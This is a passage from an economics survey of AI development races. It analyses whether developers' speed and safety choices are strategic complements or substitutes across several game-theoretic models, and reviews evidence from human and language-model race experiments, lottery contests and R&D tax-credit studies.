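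With this form, raw profits are submodular but log profits are additive. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so they are better off both keeping to the threshold if λ exceeds this. But a leader whose rival will race regardless gives up (1 − g)α of growth by keeping to the threshold, and the rival's progress lowers the leader's profit growth by the same amount either way. The leader therefore keeps to the threshold only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

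Between these two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and Fudenberg and Koh prove this for more general hazards too. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In their example between the cutoffs, a leader that paces against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once. The same slowdown is worthwhile if the rival would slow down too. A firm that is level with a racing rival has even less reason to pause, because the rival's racing alone then determines the risk.

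The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so they coincide when a rival's progress does not harm a firm's profits (β = 0). The complementarity therefore comes from β, even though the cross-partial of log profit is zero for every β. The static test does not detect it because the rival's reaction, not its current speed, makes restraint worthwhile.

Firms can match each other only if they see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh study a version in which new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the other numbers as before, their formula implies that pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is less than about 0.61 units of time. At full speed, a firm takes one unit of time to add one unit of capability.

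Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing does not depend on the exponential form. For a wide class of profit functions, and as long as the hazard stays below (1 − g)α, firms tied at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each prefers it to joint racing at every later capability level. Firms sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure.

The raw scale does matter for another kind of equilibrium, in which firms take turns advancing. With α = 2 and β = 1, each firm earns a profit rate of 2.7 if both advance by one unit. If only one does, their average rate is 3.9, because the leader gains more than the laggard loses. When the discount rate and the hazard are low enough, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms do better than by pacing, because one firm's risky development gives the other a turn later. Taking turns trades profits at one date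 against profits at another, so absolute amounts matter and the logarithm of a single date's profit is no longer a sufficient guide.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across most cognitive work. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Below a critical market size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though they expect to lose. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would harm a firm "whether they're in the market or not", so it may as well try to win.

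The same account says that if one company credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down as well, which would make speeds complements. A simple race with similar features suggests that the sign of this interaction does not change at the critical size, even though firms that expect to lose from AGI have reason to hope that nobody gets there.

This example extends the earlier race between speed and safety to N firms, where a firm's speed is now the share of its budget not spent on safety. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and failure lowers every firm's payoff by 1. In equilibrium, each firm spends a share (N − 1)/(3N − 1) on speed. The table gives this share, the value of being in the race, and the slope of a firm's best response to a single rival.

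| Firms | Share spent on speed | Value of racing | Slope of best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0.08 |

With more than three firms, each expects to lose by racing. None drops out, because that would be worse. With four firms, for example, a firm that dropped out would expect −0.27 if the others kept their speeds. The best response slopes upward on both sides of this cutoff, even though the payoff changes sign. A faster rival is more dangerous, so it lowers the value of staying in the race, even when that value is already negative. A firm then has less to lose by speeding up.

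In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the effect of resources per firm on the risk of doom does change sign at the critical size, although more resources always bring AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make the race safer when there are few firms, since firms can then increase both safety and speed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the decision of when to deploy. The cost of a catastrophe appears in both the leader's and the follower's payoff, so it cancels when a player compares the two roles. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy despite a negative expected value, rather than deterring deployment. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

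In the budget race above, a worse catastrophe slows every firm, because a firm can make its own victory safer. In Tan's model, waiting gives the second mover no protection, and the opponent accelerates by default, which restraint can't change. That assumption leaves little room for a firm's best response to rise or fall with its opponent's choice. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, set before a race begins, in which a large enough risk turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game where mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

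### Verdicts

The table covers races between two developers. "Raw sign" is the sign of the cross-partial of the payoff (the profit rate, in Fudenberg and Koh's case) before any change of scale.

| Model | Action | Payoff form | Raw sign | Best response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | safety level | win probability times own safety, plus a share of the rival's success | negative at some high safety levels | rises | artifact of scale |
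| Emery and colleagues, only the winner's safety counts | safety level | the same, with logistic luck | negative at some high safety levels | rises | artifact of scale |
| Emery and colleagues, both count | safety level | win probability times weighted safety, plus a share of the rival's success | depends on the weights | rises between equals if the winner's safety counts for more | real if the loser's counts for more |
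| Gan | research share | survival times discount times (prize term + B) | mixed | rises if the lab's chance of winning is high enough, and otherwise falls | real for a lab with poor odds, but depends on Π/B |
| Polborn | looseness of restraint | survival times effort share, minus risk | negative for a laggard | rises | artifact at levels nobody chooses, if the loosest restraint sets the risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh | speed at each date | discounted exponential profit until disaster | negative | matches the rival at intermediate risk | artifact of scale at a single date |
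| Budget race with two firms | share spent on speed | expected prize minus shared loss | negative at some low speeds | rises | artifact of scale |

Order reversal does not solve the problem in any of these models. Where the negative sign is an artifact, the developers already respond to each other in the same direction. In Gan's two-lab race, they may respond in opposite directions. Order reversal would help in Emery and colleagues' model only near a symmetric equilibrium where the loser's safety matters more than the winner's.

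### Adding a third developer

The verdict on Armstrong and colleagues' model survives. Evenly spread capabilities meet Kirkegaard's condition on likelihood ratios, so with full enmity the payoff is log-supermodular for any number of developers. The response does become weaker. With logistic luck and n equally capable developers, the slope of one developer's best response to a single rival is

(1/n)·[1 − e + 1/(n − 1)].

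With full enmity, this falls from ½ with two developers to 1/6 with three. The slopes in the budget race also keep their sign.

This conclusion is less robust if the losers' safety counts too. With three equally capable developers and full enmity, safety levels are complements at the symmetric equilibrium only if the winner's weight is above ⅔, compared with ½ for two developers. If all three count equally, each developer cuts its safety by half a unit when a rival adds one. This substitutability is real, and no reversal of order can remove it with three mutual rivals. In Gan's model, the prize needed to make speeds complements also grows with the number of labs.

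Adding a third developer weakens the verdict on Polborn's model the most. If all three are at 0.3 in the example above and a rule holds one of them to 0.1, each of the others still faces a rival at 0.3. Neither can reduce the risk by restraining itself, so both stay at 0.3. With two developers, the same rule brought the other down to 0.13. At the lowest equilibrium, the unrestrained developers have a small incentive to raise their levels if winning is worth less than three times the loss from a catastrophe, so one rival's level is then a substitute for a developer's own. A rule that binds two of the three developers still brings the third one down, because it no longer has an unrestrained rival to match.

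Polborn shows that more developers can mean less risk. If no developer's prize for winning exceeds its loss from a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is highest with two developers. For a prize worth a tenth of the loss and α = 3, it is 6.7% with two developers, 6.1% with three and 2.6% with ten. An extra unit of strength matters less to a developer with many rivals, but its loss from a catastrophe is the same. Raising α to 30, which makes a small advantage more decisive, increases the probability with two developers to 42%, so the number of developers matters less than how decisive a small advantage is.

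Fudenberg and Koh's theorem covers two firms. With three firms, if each rival's progress reduced a firm's profit growth by β, comparing joint racing with joint pacing would give a lower cutoff of (1 − g)(α − 2β), while the upper cutoff would stay at (1 − g)α. The range of risks at which both outcomes are possible would then be twice as wide. This assumes that if one firm stops pacing, the other two notice at once and both respond.

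## What do experiments and data say about how rivals respond?

Every sign in the models above follows from an assumed payoff formula. A study could test the formula by measuring how much one side changes its effort when an outside cause changes the other side's effort and everything else stays fixed. Few studies come close to doing this.

### What a measurement needs

Two rivals' efforts can rise together even when they are substitutes. If the base price in the shared market rises from 30 to 33 for both developers, each raises its effort from 10 to 11. An observer who saw only the efforts might take them for complements.

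A change that directly affects only one developer avoids this mistake. If the base price rises for Developer 1 alone, Developer 2 changes its effort only because Developer 1 expands. Dividing Developer 2's change in effort by Developer 1's therefore gives the true slope of Developer 2's best response, −½.

Repeated play causes a different problem, because reciprocity can make players' actions move together. When the same two people play a prisoner's dilemma many times, they often copy each other's last move, even though the payoffs of a single round give them no reason to match.

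### People in an idealised AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online and matched in 172 pairs. Each person played a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which added 1 to their progress, and unsafe development, which added 1.5. After the fifth round and each later round, the race ended with probability 0.2, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

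The player with more progress won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Unsafe development also earned more points in each round: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The gain is 1.4 either way, so the reason to match the rival comes from the prize, not the round payoffs. The table gives the expected gain, in points, from always choosing unsafe instead of always choosing safe, assuming each player keeps to one action for the whole race.

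| Maximum risk | Against a rival that is always safe | Against a rival that is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +50.4 | +55.8 |
| 60% | −10.4 | +21.8 |
| 90% | −46.8 | +1.4 |

At every level of risk, the gain from playing unsafe rather than safe is larger when the rival also plays unsafe, so these two plans have increasing differences. At 60% and 90% risk, matching the rival is the better of the two plans.

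From the second round on, people chose unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% treatments and found practically no difference (0.03 of a standard deviation). The 10% treatment differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, but they added that treatment later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task before the race, did not predict unsafe play.

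In the main regressions, the rival's previous action was the strongest predictor of unsafe play. The estimates imply that if a player who has just chosen safe would choose unsafe 50% of the time when the rival has also just chosen safe, that player would choose unsafe about 65% of the time when the rival has just chosen unsafe.

The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han specified in advance gives a weaker effect, from 50% to 57%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, because in a reckless pair, unsafe moves follow unsafe moves even if neither player reacts to the other. But this may overcorrect, since a pair's general level over nine or so rounds partly results from the players' reactions to each other.

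Falling behind also affected choices, but less consistently. When both players had just chosen safe, each further step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. Players who had just chosen unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again when they were ahead. Regressions that don't separate these cases show slightly more unsafe play by players who were ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations are not causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. Once a purely selfish player knows how far ahead or behind it is, the rival's last move should matter mainly because it helps predict the rival's next moves. But retaliation would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could have a computer play one side from a randomly drawn script and tell the participant that the script ignores their moves.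 Participants who still matched the computer's moves could not be doing so to influence it.

The participants also responded to payoffs much less than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. When earnings strongly affect which strategies spread, the model predicts unsafe play of about 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk. The model fits the participants best when earnings hardly matter.

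In this game, only a player who wins or ties risks a setback, much as in the formal AI race models in which only the winner's safety matters. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about races in which one developer's accident harms everyone.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play this race and compared their choices with the human data. They also trained a statistical model for each group of players to predict a player's next choice from the player's last action, the rival's last action, the gap in progress, the maximum risk and the round. The last column of the table shows how much the predictions relied on the rival's last action.

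| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Weight on the rival's last action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option almost as often as people did, but its choices barely depended on what the rival had just done. Average effort is therefore weak evidence of how a player responds to a rival.

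The 43% figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. The model chose the unsafe action in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Both players in a race did this, so their actions matched because they reacted to the same risk, as when the base price rises for both developers in the shared market. Pham and colleagues therefore do not count the 43% as reciprocity.

People's play also varied much more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. Three of the patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's.

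The models' choices depended heavily on the prompt. Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, which raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way. They also tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A response curve measured from such a model may not reflect the game's payoffs.

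In races with three, four and five models, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84%. These figures do not isolate the effect of competition, because adding players also changed the round payoffs and the prompt.

### Laboratory lottery contests

Lottery contests allow a sharper test of whether people best-respond, because theory gives the exact best-response curve. With a unit cost of 1, a player's best response rises until its rivals' total effort reaches a quarter of the prize, and then falls. With four identical players, equilibrium lies well inside the falling part. Each player spends 3/16 of the prize, and a player whose rivals together spend one more unit should cut back by about a third of a unit.

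Roman Sheremeta and several co-authors ran six experiments of this kind in groups of four. In two of them, 96 players faced the same opponents in every round, and in the other four, 183 players got new opponents each round. Average effort was 181% of the equilibrium level with fixed opponents and 208% with changing ones. If three rivals each spend that much, their total exceeds the prize, so the best response is to spend nothing.

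A later analysis sorted players by how they reacted to their opponents' effort in the previous round. With fixed opponents, 58% of players spent more after their opponents had spent more. Only 9% first raised and then cut their spending as their opponents spent more, which is the pattern theory predicts. They began to cut back when opponents spent about half the prize each, compared with a predicted turning point of a twelfth of the prize each. The remaining third cut their spending slightly and then raised it.

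When players faced new opponents each round, only 25% matched what their opponents had done. Static complementarity cannot explain the difference, because the payoffs of a single round give players no more reason to match when they keep the same opponents. Reciprocity can, since players have more reason to return a favour or a slight when they will meet the same people again. Groups with more matchers also spent less on average. However, the two settings were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

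Players in such contests often seem not to best-respond. Masiliunas, Mengel and Reiss (2014), in *Behavioral Variation in Tullock Contests*, found that only 7% of choices in a standard contest matched the equilibrium, about the share that random choice would produce. Differences in players' attitudes to risk or to other people's earnings could not explain this. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, replaced participants who performed poorly, and competition became less intense. Overspending in the laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to the behavior of firms that go bankrupt when they overspend.

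Even a clean response curve would not reveal the win probability function, because the curve also depends on what players want. Suppose two players compete in a lottery contest for 100 points, and each cares only about how far its payoff exceeds the other's. The best response to a rival effort of y is then √(200y) − y, which peaks at y = 50, compared with y = 25 for players who care only about their own payoffs. As the rival's effort rises from 25 to 36 to 49, a player who cares about the difference raises its effort from 45.7 to 48.9 to 50. With the same win probability function, a player who cares only about its own payoff lowers its effort from 25 to 24 to 21.

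### Research spending by competing firms

For real firms, a change in tax rules is the closest thing to an outside change in a rival's effort. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, studied research and development (R&D) at listed US companies. Another firm's research can help a company by producing knowledge the company can use, or hurt it by taking its customers. To separate the two effects, they separately measured how much firms overlap in the technologies they patent and in the markets where they sell.

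*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. It related each firm's R&D, as a share of sales, to its rivals' accumulated R&D, weighted by how much their markets overlap. When rivals' R&D was 10% higher, the firm's own R&D share was about 0.5% higher. (The paper gives 5.4%, but its coefficient of 0.054 relates two logarithms, so the figure should be 0.54%.) The corresponding figure from Bloom and colleagues' earlier sample of 705 firms is about 0.8%. Rivals' research also lowered a firm's market value, as it does in a race where the loser gets little.

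These correlations could reflect a common cause, such as a new market that attracts every firm. To address this, Lucking and colleagues used changes in federal and state R&D tax credits, which affect firms differently depending on where their inventors work. When they used only the variation in rivals' R&D predicted by tax rules, the estimate was almost the same, at 0.5%, but less precise and significant only at the 10% level. If a firm and its rivals do research in the same states, the same credit also makes the firm's own research cheaper, so the estimate is reliable only to the extent that it excludes this effect.

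Because R&D is measured as a share of sales, the estimate could also arise without any response from firms. If rivals' research reduces a firm's sales by 0.5% and the firm does not change its R&D budget, its R&D share still rises by about 0.5%.

The estimate is also an average over many firms and industries. In a lottery contest between unequal rivals, the two responses have opposite signs, so their average could be close to zero. The data therefore do not show that research is a strategic complement for every firm, and they are even weaker evidence about a handful of AI developers.

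If the estimate measures a response, it counts against models in which typical rivals always slow down in response, such as a race between equal firms that pay for all their speed at the start and discount the future. A clearly negative estimate would have counted against the race in which firms pay as they go and the loser gets nothing, because a firm's best response there always rises with its rival's speed.

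Several models fit the positive estimate equally well. In the pay-as-you-go example with a cost of h², no interest and n equal firms, a 1% rise in the rivals' combined speed raises a firm's own speed by 1/(2n) percent in equilibrium. With ten firms, each would respond by 0.05%, in line with the estimate. Two firms would respond by the same amount if they paid only about 26% of their costs as the race went on and the rest at the start. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know how many firms are in the race and how much of their spending they could avoid if they lost early.
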